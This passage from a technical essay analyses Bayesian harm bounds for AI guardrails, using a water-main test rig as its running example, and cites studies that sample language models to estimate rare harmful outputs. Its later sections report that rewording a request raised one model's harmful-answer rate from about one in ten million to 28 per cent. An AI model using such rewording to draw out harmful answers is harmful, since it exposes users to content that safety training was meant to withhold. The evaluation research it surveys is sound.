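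Lemma 3.2 applies to any non-negative, bounded quantity f that depends on the theory and perhaps on the data so far. From some sample size N onwards, any theory that maximises posterior weight times f has a value of f at least as large as the true theory's. Proposition 3.3, the guarantee for the weighted rule, is the special case in which f is the probability of harm in a given context. The lemma would also cover a rule for the expected repair bill, provided the bill has a maximum.

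### Doob's argument

Part (a) follows from Doob's theorem. The proof starts with an imaginary experiment in which a lottery picks a theory according to the prior weights, and the data then come from that theory. In this experiment, a theory's posterior weight is the probability, given the data so far, that the lottery picked it.

These weights behave like the value of a fair game. On the rig they start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the chance of an incident on the first run, averaged over the lottery, is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.072. An incident would raise the weight of the 10 per cent theory from 0.3 to 0.417, and a clean run would lower it to 0.291. The expected new weight is 0.072 × 0.417 + 0.928 × 0.291, which is 0.3 again. (The gambler in the three-theory case also played a fair game, but his was fair when the true theory generated the data. This one is fair only on average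 over the lottery.)

By Doob's martingale convergence theorem, a fair game whose value always lies between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. Suppose a trader buys a share in the weight whenever it falls below 0.4 and sells whenever it rises above 0.6. Each completed trade earns at least 0.2, and a last purchase that is never sold loses at most 0.4. The trader's expected profit in a fair game can't be positive, so the expected number of completed trades is at most 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weight therefore has no chance of swinging between these levels for ever, and the same argument works for any other pair of levels.

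The weight converges to the probability that the lottery picked the theory, given the whole infinite record. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of any event in that record is its probability under the picked theory. Any two theories assign different probabilities to some event, so the infinite record determines which one the lottery picked. That theory's weight goes to 1 and the other weights go to 0. When the theories form a continuum, the hard part of the proof is showing that the function from infinite records to theories is regular enough for probability theory to handle. Miller does this with a deep theorem about measurable sets. A countable class has only countably many pairs of theories to tell apart, so this difficulty does not arise.

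So far the result is about a theory that a lottery picked. But the company has one rig, and no lottery set its incident rate. Let F(τ) be the probability that the weights fail to concentrate when τ is the true theory. Doob's theorem implies that

P(τ₁) × F(τ₁) + P(τ₂) × F(τ₂) + P(τ₃) × F(τ₃) + … = 0.

None of these terms is negative, so each must be zero. Even if a theory has a prior weight of one in two million, F(τ) must be zero, because one two-millionth of any positive number is positive. The result therefore no longer depends on the lottery and holds for every theory with a positive prior weight.

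Miller discusses the well-known objection that Doob's theorem allows failure on any set of theories to which the prior gives no weight. If the prior puts all its weight on one theory, the theorem is true but useless for the rest. He replies that a well-chosen prior keeps the set of possible failures very small. In a countable class, the company can make this set empty by giving every theory some weight.

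Part (b) then follows, because once the true theory's weight stays above one half, all its rivals together have less than one half, and none of them can match it.

### From the heaviest theory to the harm bound

Take any sample size from N onwards, and let the chosen theory be one that maximises weight times f. Then

weight(true) × f(chosen) ≥ weight(chosen) × f(chosen) ≥ weight(true) × f(true).

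The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the right-hand one holds because the chosen theory has the largest product of weight and f. Dividing by weight(true) gives f(chosen) ≥ f(true), which is Lemma 3.2. When f is the harm probability, the weighted rule reports a value at least as large as the true harm probability.

Because f has a ceiling and the weights add up to 1, only finitely many products can exceed any given positive number. One of those products must therefore be the largest.

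### What the theorem's N is

The theorem guarantees an N for every record outside a set of probability 0, but N depends on the record. If the rig starts with 35 clean runs, for example, N is large. No number is large enough for every possible record, so the theorem does not guarantee that 10,000 runs, or any other number fixed in advance, will be enough.

The company also can't tell whether it has passed N. The leading theory might be the true one or a rival that has fit the data better by chance, and the data look the same in both cases. If the company knew that the true rate was 10 per cent, it could use the affinity bound from the three-theory case to show that N is at most 207 with a probability of at least 95 per cent, but then it wouldn't need a guardrail to estimate the rate.

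The bound is guaranteed from run N onwards but can hold earlier. After ten clean runs, the 2 per cent theory has far more weight than the true one, yet the weighted rule still gives 10 per cent. This is why the rule was reliable from run 157 in the earlier calculation, fifty runs before the true theory reliably had the most weight.

The proposition considers one context at a time, but a single N covers every context. The proof uses N only to ensure that the true theory has the largest weight, and the weights do not depend on what the agent proposes. From N onwards, the inequality holds for every pressure, every valve and every definition of harm at once. This matters if the agent searches through thousands of proposals for one whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Such a search may well succeed before N, but it cannot succeed from N onwards.

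### Rivals that crowd around the truth

Doob's argument gives no idea how large N might be. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves that the heaviest theory eventually stops changing, using an argument that allows some calculation. (MDL, or minimum description length, prefers the theory with the shortest combined description of itself and the data. When description lengths match the prior, this is the heaviest theory.) The proof uses the inequality behind the gambler's game: if a rival starts with a fraction r of the true theory's weight, the probability that it ever catches up is at most r. The prior weights have a finite sum, so if the rivals are sorted by weight, those far enough down the list have a total weight as small as one likes. With high probability none of them ever leads, which leaves only finitely many rivals to consider.

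Suppose the true rate is 10 per cent and the true theory has a prior weight of 1/2. The rival theories put the rate at 5, 7.5, 8.75 per cent and so on, each halving the remaining gap, with prior weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The rivals from the sixth onwards have a combined prior weight 1/32 that of the true theory, so the chance that any of them ever matches its posterior weight is at most about 3 per cent. Combining this with the affinity bound for the first five gives a probability of at least 95 per cent that the true theory has the largest posterior weight from about 164,000 runs onwards.

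Almost all of that wait is due to the fifth rival, whose rate of 9.69 per cent is close to the true rate. If the company cares only about theories that understate the rate by a factor of two or more, only the 5 per cent theory matters, and 497 runs are enough for the same level of confidence.

Each rival's odds fall exponentially, at a rate set by its KL divergence from the truth. On this list, each rival's divergence is about a quarter of the previous one's, so no single exponential rate holds for all of them. After 10,000 runs, the rivals from the fifth onwards have each lost less than one unit of log odds on average, and together they began with 1/16 of the true theory's weight. After a million runs, only the rivals from the eighth onwards have lost so little, and together they began with 1/128, so a hundred times as much data has reduced the unresolved share only eightfold.

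The unresolved share can fall much more slowly under a different prior. If the rivals' half of the weight is split in proportion to 1/k², where k is the position on the list, the same hundredfold increase reduces the unresolved share only from 13 to 8 per cent of the true theory's weight.

The central limit theorem, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest as a route to rates, does not remove this difficulty. On the crowded list, the variances of the log-odds steps are bounded, as their suggestion requires, and shrink towards zero along the list. But the drift shrinks too, and the waiting time that the theorem gives for a rival grows as the rival's drift gets smaller. A rate for the whole class would also need a lower limit on the drift, which a list that crowds around the truth doesn't have.

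### Does the report converge to the true value?

From N onwards, the weighted rule's report is at least the true harm probability. The two are equal once no rival's product of weight and harm probability exceeds the true theory's. Since a rival's harm probability is at most 1, this holds whenever every rival's posterior odds against the truth are below the true harm probability. If the true harm probability is above zero, the odds eventually fall below it and stay there, because their sum tends to zero. From then on, the report equals the true harm probability.

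This takes longer when the harm is rarer. Leaving aside the rig's 2 per cent theory, suppose the 30 per cent theory attributes the incidents to a fault that would make some actions certain to go wrong. The table uses the average drift of 0.116 per run and prior odds of 1 to 3 to estimate when the rules stop taking this alarmist theory into account.

| True harm probability of the action | Weighted rule exact after about | Set rule (α = 0.025) exact after about |
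|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 runs | 22 runs |
| 0.1% | 50 runs | 22 runs |
| One in a million | 109 runs | 22 runs |
| 0 | never | 22 runs |

With a single rival, the wait for the weighted rule grows only with the logarithm of the rarity of the harm. Rivals that crowd around the truth can make the wait much longer. If every rival on the crowded list predicted certain harm from an action whose true harm probability is 0.1 per cent, the rule would need roughly three million runs at the average drift. The time at which the report becomes exact also varies between contexts, whereas N does not. If some contexts have arbitrarily small harm probabilities, there may be no time after which the report is exact in all of them.

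### When the true probability is zero

In the last row of the table, the true theory gives the action no chance of harm, so its product of weight and harm probability is zero. Any rival with positive weight and a positive harm probability has a larger product, and a rival's weight reaches exactly zero only if it gave zero probability to something that happened. After 1,000 typical runs, the 30 per cent theory's weight is about 10⁻⁵¹, but the weighted rule still picks it and gives a harm probability of 100 per cent.

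The bound is valid, since 100 per cent is no less than the true harm probability of zero, and Proposition 3.3 still holds. But the guardrail will block a safe action forever because of a theory that the data have refuted beyond reasonable doubt.

This happens because the weighted rule is equivalent to picking the heaviest theory under an altered prior, as long as each theory's harm probability in the context does not change with the data. To get the altered prior, the company multiplies each theory's prior weight by its harm probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the harm is an incident on the rig's next run, the altered weights of the 2, 10 and 30 per cent theories are 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. If the true theory's harm probability is zero, its altered weight is also zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

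In a finite class, the rule then settles on the rival closest to the truth in KL divergence among those that predict any harm, whatever chance of harm that rival gives. On the rig, the 2 per cent theory is closer to the truth than the 30 per cent one. If the 2 per cent theory gives the action a 1 per cent chance of harm, the report settles at 1 per cent. If it gives zero, the rule settles on the alarmist theory.

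The set rule doesn't have this defect because it selects theories by weight before it evaluates harm. When the true theory ranks first by weight, the rule drops any rival with less than α times the true theory's weight. By part (a), all the rivals eventually fall below that level together. Only the true theory then remains, so the report becomes exact in every context at once, including those with no risk.

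The weighted rule still has an advantage in small samples. Suppose a theory with a posterior weight of 0.02 predicts certain harm and all the others assign harm a probability of 1 per cent. The weighted rule gives 100 per cent, whereas the set rule with α = 0.025 drops the theory and gives 1 per cent. If the unlikely theory were true, only the weighted rule would have blocked the action.

### What the prior weight guarantees

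Some guarantees for countable classes depend only on the prior weight w of the true theory. The best known comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, and concerns the posterior average, which is the probability of the next observation averaged over all theories by their posterior weight. The expected sum of this average's squared errors, over all possible outcomes and all time, is at most ln(1/w).

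The proof uses the sum S in Bayes' formula, which is the probability that the average assigns to the whole record. S is at least as large as the true theory's term, w times its likelihood, so the true theory's lead over the average in log-likelihood is at most ln(1/w). Each prediction increases that lead, in expectation, by at least the square of the average's error. The expected sum of the squared errors is therefore at most ln(1/w).

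The bound is small even when the true theory has a very low prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, ln(1/w) is 13.8. On the rig, the expected number of runs in which the posterior average misses the true incident rate by more than 5 percentage points is then at most 2,800, however long the company operates it. Hutter gives the result for data of any kind, i.i.d. or not. He also gives a related bound in squared Hellinger distance, and the probability of exceeding that bound by c is at most e^(−c/2).

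The bound limits only the sum of the errors, so it does not tell the company when they will occur. It also covers only things that appear in the data. If the observations have never included a burst, the average probability of a burst can stay wrong for ever without adding to that sum.

The guarantee is much weaker when only the heaviest theory makes the predictions. Poland and Hutter show that the expected total of squared errors is then at most 21/w, which is 21 million for a truth with a prior weight of one in a million. They also show that this bound can't be improved, apart from the constant factor, even for coin flips. In their example the true coin is fair and the N rivals have biases of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, all with equal prior weight. The total error is at least (N − 4)/84, so it grows in proportion to the length of the list instead of its logarithm. They consider this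 tolerable in practice because the error at any one time falls in proportion to 1/n for a very long time.

The same bound applies to the weighted rule, with w replaced by the truth's weight under the altered prior. For an incident on the rig, that weight is 5/12 and the bound is about 50. For a rare harm, the weight can be tiny, which makes the bound correspondingly weak.

The company can do better by penalising unlikely theories more heavily. The information theorists Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover analysed such methods in 1991, and a later paper, *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, turns their result into a bound that holds for every sample size. If the statistician squares the prior weights before multiplying by the likelihood and picks the theory with the largest product, the expected squared Hellinger distance between that theory and the truth is at most ln(1/w)/n. With a prior weight w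 of one in a million and n = 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.0014, about a twelfth of the squared distance between the rig's 2 and 10 per cent theories.

Without the squaring, no such bound exists, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. Suppose each observation is the identifying number of a valve that has leaked, out of an enormous stock. The true theory has a prior weight of 1/4 and gives every valve the same chance. For a planned sample of n leaks, add 2ⁿ rivals, each spreading its probability evenly over its own random half of the valves, and divide the remaining 3/4 of the prior equally among them. If a rival's half contains all n leaks, the rival makes them 2ⁿ times as likely as the true theory does, and it then has three times the true theory's weight. The chance of this is only about 1 in 2ⁿ for any one rival, but there are 2ⁿ rivals, and the probability that it happens for at least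 one is at least 39 per cent, however large n is.

The 2025 theorem holds for each of these classes, and N is finite. But the truth has a prior weight of 1/4 in all of them, so the company cannot calculate how much data is enough from this weight alone. A rival theory with three times the truth's weight can make the weighted rule understate the harm by up to a factor of three.

The rivals in this example are all far from the truth, so slow concentration does not require crowding. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different example. They start from a known prior that gives weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth but whose posterior fails to concentrate. They then put half the weight on the truth and half on the original prior. By Doob's theorem, the posterior now concentrates. But it cannot do so exponentially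 fast, because a theorem of Barron's implies that the posterior under the original prior would then concentrate too. They write that the example surprised them because they had believed that concentration for i.i.d. data was always exponential.

A prior whose weights fall off quickly avoids the problem in the valve example. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* proves a bound of order 1/n for the plain heaviest theory when, for instance, the square roots of the prior weights have a finite sum that does not grow with the sample. Both the crowded list of rates and the altered prior meet this condition. For an incident on the next run, the expected squared Hellinger distance between the weighted rule's choice and the truth is at most about 1.64/n. After 10,000 runs, this corresponds to an error of roughly one percentage point in the rate. The company needs some 164,000 runs before it can be confident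 that the true theory leads the list, but the reported rate is close to the truth long before then.

### When later observations carry no information

Doob's proof uses the i.i.d. assumption only to show that the weights settle on the true theory. The weights settle down for any kind of data, because each weight's expected next value, averaging over the theories by their current weights, equals its current value. But for them to settle on the true theory, an infinite record must be enough to determine which theory is true, and it may not be if the data aren't i.i.d.

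Remark B.2 in the 2025 paper gives a simple example in which two theories disagree only about the first observation. The main text refers to Remark B.1 for the need for i.i.d. data, but in that remark the data are i.i.d. and the true theory is in the class with a prior weight of zero. In a water company version of the B.2 example, there are two theories about a valve, each with a prior weight of 1/2. The true theory is that the valve comes from a bad batch and had only a 5 per cent chance of passing its factory inspection, and the rival is that it is sound and was certain to pass. The valve passed, so the true theory's weight falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent, and stays there because both theories give every later reading the same probabilities.

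Suppose the true theory gives a 20 per cent chance of harm from raising the pressure and the rival gives 2 per cent. The products are 0.0095 for the true theory and 0.019 for the rival, so the weighted rule picks the rival and reports 2 per cent for ever. Proposition 3.3 doesn't apply because the inspection and the readings have different distributions. The set rule with α = 0.025 still includes the true theory and reports 20 per cent, consistent with its guarantee, which holds for data of any kind.

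Differences between theories can also fade gradually. Choi and Ramamoorthi consider readings that equal a slope times a known setting, plus random noise, where the squares of the settings have a finite sum. For example, the company might try to learn how strongly leakage responds to pressure by changing the pressure by 1 bar on the first day, half a bar on the second, a quarter on the third and so on. The squares of these changes add up to 4/3. Infinitely many such readings therefore contain only as much information about the slope as one and a third readings at 1 bar, so Doob's conclusion fails even though the readings are independent.

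In other cases the heaviest theory never stops changing, and then there is no N. Poland and Hutter construct two theories, one of them true, for which this happens with a probability of at least 3/4.

Solomonoff's bound still holds in all these examples, so the average predictions of the next observation become accurate. In another example by Poland and Hutter, the heaviest theory stays wrong forever while its predictions converge rapidly to the true ones. That is enough for forecasting, but a guardrail relies on the theory's harm probabilities, and accurate predictions of leakage readings do not correct those.

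## An incident rate that can take any value

A list of incident rates leaves gaps, however long it is. The company could instead allow the rate to be any number between 0 and 1 and use a uniform prior, under which the prior weight of a range of rates is its length. The range from 5 to 15 per cent then has a weight of 0.1. A single rate has no length, so its weight is zero, and that includes the true one. The 2025 theorem needs a positive prior weight on the true theory, so it does not apply. (The company could give some rates positive weight, but only countably many of them, and the interval contains far more than that.)

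The calculation therefore uses a density, a curve whose area over a range is the weight of that range. After k incidents in n runs, the posterior density of the rate θ is proportional to

θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The posterior over the incident rate is a beta distribution. With 10 incidents in 100 runs, it peaks at 10 per cent and has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

### What is left of Doob's theorem

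In a countable class, Doob's theorem makes the sum of prior weight times failure probability zero, so every term must be zero. On a continuum the sum becomes an integral,

∫ F(θ) dθ = 0,

where F(θ) is the probability that the posterior fails to concentrate when θ is the true rate. An integral can be zero even if F equals 1 at some isolated points. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues name this as the step at which their proof needs a countable class.

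Doob's theorem still gives concentration, meaning that the posterior weight of any interval around the true rate tends to 1, but it allows exceptions on a set of rates with prior probability zero. With a uniform prior, such a set has total length zero, but it could include every fraction between 0 and 1, so the theorem alone can't rule out failure at exactly 1/10. Miller concedes this point to the theorem's critics.

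The posterior for an incident rate concentrates at the true rate, whatever that rate is, including 0 and 1. The posterior mean, (k + 1)/(n + 2), tends to the true rate by the law of large numbers, and the posterior variance is at most 1/(4(n + 3)), which tends to zero.

### The weighted rule is too low half the time

The nearest equivalent of the weighted rule multiplies the posterior density by the harm probability and picks the rate with the largest product. If the harm is an incident on the next run, the harm probability is θ itself, and the product is proportional to θᵏ⁺¹ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Its logarithm has slope zero where (k + 1)/θ = (n − k)/(1 − θ), so the rule reports

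(k + 1)/(n + 1).

With 10 incidents in 100 runs, the reported rate is 10.9 per cent. The harm factor raises the reported rate less than one percentage point above the observed frequency, and the rule includes no other safety margin.

Let θ₀ be the true rate. The report is too low when (k + 1)/(n + 1) < θ₀, which rearranges to

k < nθ₀ − (1 − θ₀).

The expected number of incidents is nθ₀, so the rule fails whenever the observed number falls short of that by more than 1 − θ₀, which is less than one incident. The standard deviation of the number of incidents is √(nθ₀(1 − θ₀)). At a true rate of 10 per cent, the margin is 0.9 incidents, while the standard deviation is 3 after 100 runs and 30 after 10,000. The margin becomes negligible relative to the standard deviation as n grows, and by the central limit theorem the probability of failure tends to one half.

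More data do not end the failures either, because k − nθ₀ is a random walk whose average step is zero. With probability 1, such a walk keeps returning below any fixed level, so there is no N after which the report stays at or above the truth.

The failures get smaller with more runs. After 10,000 runs at a true rate of 10 per cent, a typical failure is about 0.3 percentage points, which would rarely change the decision of a guardrail with a 20 per cent threshold. A failure of that size would matter if the threshold were close to the true rate, or if a small change in the rate made a large difference to the harm.

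A density also depends on how the incident rate is expressed. If the company described the same beliefs in terms of the log-odds of an incident, the density would gain a factor of θ(1 − θ) and the rule would give (k + 2)/(n + 3). After 100 runs without an incident, the rule gives 0.99 per cent using the rate and 1.94 per cent using the log-odds, although the rig and the prior beliefs are the same.

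### The same problem on a fine grid

The theorem still holds on a grid of rates, and an N exists, but N depends on the grid's spacing. Suppose the company gives equal prior weight to every rate from 1 to 99 per cent in one-point steps, and the true rate is 10 per cent. The true theory has the largest weight when the observed frequency is within about half a step of 10 per cent. The observed frequency typically differs from the true rate by 0.3/√n, so n must be large compared with 1/(spacing)². A normal approximation gives the following values.

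| Spacing of the grid | N is at most this, with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 18,000 runs |
| 0.1 points | 1.8 million runs |
| 0.01 points | 180 million runs |

Making the grid ten times finer multiplies N by a hundred. If the incident rate can take any value, the spacing is zero and N is infinite. A company that has proved its harm bound on a grid should therefore not expect the proof to hold when it makes the grid finer for accuracy.

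### An upper credible bound

We can calculate how much posterior probability lies above a given rate instead of looking for a single cautious theory. The true rate has a 5 per cent posterior probability of exceeding the 95 per cent upper credible bound. Because the bound is defined by the probability of a range of rates, it picks out the same rate whatever units we use.

The next table compares it with the weighted rule at a true rate of 10 per cent. The last column shows the credible bound for a record in which exactly 10 per cent of the runs had an incident.

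| Runs | Weighted rule too low | Credible bound too low | Credible bound on a typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 49.5% | 4.9% | 10.5% |

The gap between the credible bound and the true incident rate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the bound's chance of being too low settles near 5 per cent and stays there. Over a long enough period of use, the credible bound will be too low again and again, though much less often than the weighted rule.

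If the company wants a guarantee for all sample sizes at once, it can compare the posterior with the prior, as in the three-theory case. The uniform prior density is 1 everywhere, so with a tolerance of 5 per cent the company keeps every rate whose posterior density is at least 0.05 and reports the highest. The chance that the reported rate is ever too low is at most 5 per cent. With probability 1 it is also too low only finitely often, because the posterior density at the true rate grows roughly as √n while chance fluctuations reduce it by much smaller factors. This restores the guarantee that the weighted rule lost on the continuum. After 10,000 runs with 1,000 incidents, the reported rate is 11.2 per cent instead of 10.5, which seems an acceptable increase for a guardrail in constant use. After 100 clean runs the increase is larger, from 2.9 per cent to 7.3.

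### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The 1/√n speed is not special to incident rates. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives it for any class of theories that a fixed number of parameters describes, under some conditions. Miller (2021), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, gives a version with every condition explicit. For i.i.d. data from a theory in the class, they amount to the following:

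- The true parameter values θ₀ are not on the edge of the allowed range.
- The prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀.
- Near θ₀, the log-likelihood per observation has three continuous derivatives, and the third stays bounded as the data accumulate.
- The Fisher information I(θ₀), which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the truth, is positive definite. Any small change in the parameters, in any direction, must then make a detectable difference to the data.
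- Theories far from θ₀ do not fit almost as well as the truth in the long run.

Then, for large n, the posterior is approximately normal:

θ | data ≈ Normal(θ̂, I(θ₀)⁻¹ ÷ n),

where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter value. More exactly, if one centres the posterior at θ̂ and stretches it by √n, its total variation distance from the normal distribution with covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹ goes to zero. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Miller proves that the conditions hold with probability 1 for most of the standard families of distributions, which covers incident rates strictly between 0 and 1. For a rate, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the posterior standard deviation is about √(θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n). This is the 3 percentage points after 100 runs.

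The formula no longer contains the prior, so two engineers who start with different smooth priors will end up with nearly the same posterior. A 95 per cent credible bound will be too low in about 5 per cent of records, whatever the true rate is. Without the theorem, the 5 per cent figure holds only on average over true rates drawn from the prior.

A guardrail needs a bound on the probability of harm, which may be a function h of several parameters. If h is smooth and its gradient ∇h is not zero at θ₀, h is nearly a straight line over the small region where the posterior has its weight, and its posterior is approximately normal too. The 95 per cent upper bound is then about

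h(θ̂) + 1.645 × √(∇h(θ̂)ᵀ I(θ̂)⁻¹ ∇h(θ̂) ÷ n).

The gradient measures how fast the harm probability changes with each parameter, and the inverse Fisher information measures how uncertain the parameters still are after one observation. If the harm probability hardly depends on a parameter, even large uncertainty about that parameter barely widens the bound.

Suppose a burst requires both a pump surge and a stuck relief valve, and the two occur independently. The company tests each part separately 10,000 times and sees 100 surges and 100 stuck valves. The estimated burst probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Each element of the gradient is 0.01 and each inverse information is 0.0099, so the standard deviation of h is √(2 × 0.01² × 0.0099 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.000014, and the upper bound is about 1.23 in 10,000. If the company instead tested the pump and valve together and counted only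 bursts, it would need about half a million runs to get a bound that low. Separate testing needs fewer runs only because of the independence assumption. If grit in the water both caused surges and jammed valves, the bound would be wrong.

### When there are no incidents to count

The normal approximation needs a fair number of incidents, however many runs there are. After 100 runs without an incident, θ̂ and the estimated standard deviation are both 0, so the formula above gives an upper bound of exactly zero, and a guardrail that used it would treat a clean record as proof of safety.

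The exact posterior is more sensible. Its density is 101 × (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, and the weight above a rate u is (1 − u)¹⁰¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/101) ≈ 2.9 per cent.

The weighted rule's 0.99 per cent is a poor bound by comparison, because the true rate has a 37 per cent posterior probability of exceeding it.

A bound of 2.9 per cent is far too high for a serious accident. To bring it down to one in a million, (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ⁺¹ must fall to 0.05, which takes about three million clean runs. A single incident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. A rig that is safer than the target can still fail. If its true rate were half the target, it would get through three million runs without an incident only 22 per cent of the time, and even at a tenth of the target it would have at least one incident about one time in four.

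The prior matters again here, because a true rate of zero is at the edge of the range and violates the theorem's first condition. Bochkina and Green (2014), in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*, derive the limit that applies instead. If the prior density near zero behaves like θ to the power α − 1, the posterior of n × θ tends to a gamma distribution with shape α, so the uncertainty shrinks as 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n. However large n gets, the posterior still depends on α, which the statistician chooses.

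| Prior near zero | 95% bound after n clean runs | Clean runs to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 1) | 3.00/n | 3 million |
| Jeffreys, a common default (α = 1/2) | 1.92/n | 1.9 million |
| α = 0.05 | 0.27/n | 270,000 |

The bottom row needs about a tenth of the testing because the prior put most of its weight very close to zero. Bochkina and Green point out that lowering α can make the interval as short as one likes, even after a single observation. A regulator who receives a Bayesian certificate for a rare harm should therefore ask about the prior before asking how many tests were run.

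### Counting without a prior

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, needs no prior. After k incidents in n runs, its one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the highest incident rate at which k or fewer incidents would still have a probability of at least 5 per cent. With no incidents, the bound u solves (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so 100 clean runs give a bound of 2.95 per cent. For large n, u is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the bound falls below the true rate with a probability of at most 5 per cent, whatever that rate is.

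The upper credible bound under a uniform prior equals the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for the same record with one clean run added. Because of this added run, the credible bound's failure rate can slightly exceed 5 per cent. For example, it is 5.06 per cent when the true incident rate is 2.94 per cent and there are 100 runs.

This method suits language models because a developer can give a model the same prompt repeatedly, and the answers are independent draws from one distribution. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied it to small open models with a budget of only 1,000 generated tokens (word fragments) per setting. No sampled answer was harmful, but the upper ends of the two-sided 95 per cent intervals still ranged from 4 to 28 per cent. Twelve harmless answers give an upper end of 26.4 per cent, a figure that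 appears repeatedly in their results.

Their own method searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up the exact probabilities the model gives them. The sum is a certain lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, but a guardrail needs an upper bound. For a prompt asking how to rob a bank, the lower bound was about one in a million and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound was 10 per cent.

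Larger samples reveal more harmful behaviour than ordinary safety tests do. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get round the training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful one. With 10,000 random answers per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one. For each of the remaining requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful answers, so the data would not exclude 300 harmful answers if users sent that request a million times.

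The rates of rarer outputs are even harder to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, drew 1,048,576 stories from a tiny story-writing model to measure how often one opening led to a toxic story. Thirteen of the stories were toxic, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.66 to 2.1 in 100,000, so even with a million samples the upper limit is about three times the lower.

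Both groups tried to use fewer samples. Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and reweighted the answers by how likely the original was to give them. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Liu and colleagues kept the original model but periodically copied the partly written stories that looked most likely to turn toxic and dropped some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In one of their better configurations, runs of 14,336 samples averaged 1.29 in 100,000, close to the reference value, but the standard deviation was 2.0 in 100,000, about as good as doubling the number of direct samples. A single run's estimate can be far too low, and a few were zero, so these estimates can't serve as upper bounds without a further allowance for error.

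Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the same arithmetic in terms of odds. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the harm rate. It multiplies the odds of a 0.1 per cent rate against a 0.05 per cent rate by only 0.77. If a rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean independent tests cannot halve its odds against a rate half as large. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

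### Which context the samples come from

Clopper–Pearson uses no prior assumptions about the world, so it gives no information about any context except the one sampled. Angell and colleagues show that a context can be as narrow as a single wording of a request. They had another model reword requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more dangerous. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million in the original wording and 28 per cent in the worst rewording. Even millions of harmless answers to the original would not have ruled out a high rate for the rewording.

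A developer can sample the prompts as well as the answers. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of the others would be, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so both groups came from the same distribution. Users who search for wording that produces a harmful answer do not send random requests. Sampling also misses any harmful answer that the judge, usually another model, does not flag.

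For the old main, the company can't even collect the sample, because that would mean raising the pressure to 7 bar three million times and counting the bursts. A year of operation at 5 bar without a burst provides no trials at 7 bar for a Clopper–Pearson bound. A theory of how corroded joints leak and fail assigns a burst probability at both pressures, so leakage readings at 5 bar can change the estimate for 7 bar.

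## Theories with infinitely many parameters

A theory that uses leakage readings at 5 bar to predict bursts at 7 must assume something about how the two are related. If the company doesn't know the shape of that relation, it can put a prior over all smooth curves, or use a neural network large enough to approximate any of them. No fixed number of parameters describes such a class. Much simpler data can also require infinitely many parameters. If the rig's relief valve takes a whole number of seconds to open after a surge, and the company assumes nothing about the delay, a theory needs a separate probability for 1 second, 2 seconds, 3 seconds and so on without end.

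As with a single continuous rate, the true theory usually has zero prior weight, but the prior can still give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, note that this is enough for concentration when an observation can take only finitely many values, like the roll of a die, and for smooth classes with a fixed number of parameters. For a die with infinitely many faces, the posterior can fail to concentrate even when the prior meets this condition.

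### Freedman's example

Suppose the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many values. Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that, for any wrong distribution, some prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth, but its posterior concentrates on that wrong distribution with probability 1.

In one version, the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the posterior settles on one with parameter 3/4. In the relief valve example, the valve has a 1 in 4 chance of opening in each second, but the company becomes certain that the chance is 3 in 4. The true probability of a delay of more than k seconds is (3/4)ᵏ, and the posterior settles on (1/4)ᵏ, which is too low by a factor of 3ᵏ.

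| Delay longer than | True probability | Value the posterior settles on | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 24% | 1 in 1,024 | 243 |
| 10 seconds | 5.6% | 1 in 1.05 million | 59,049 |
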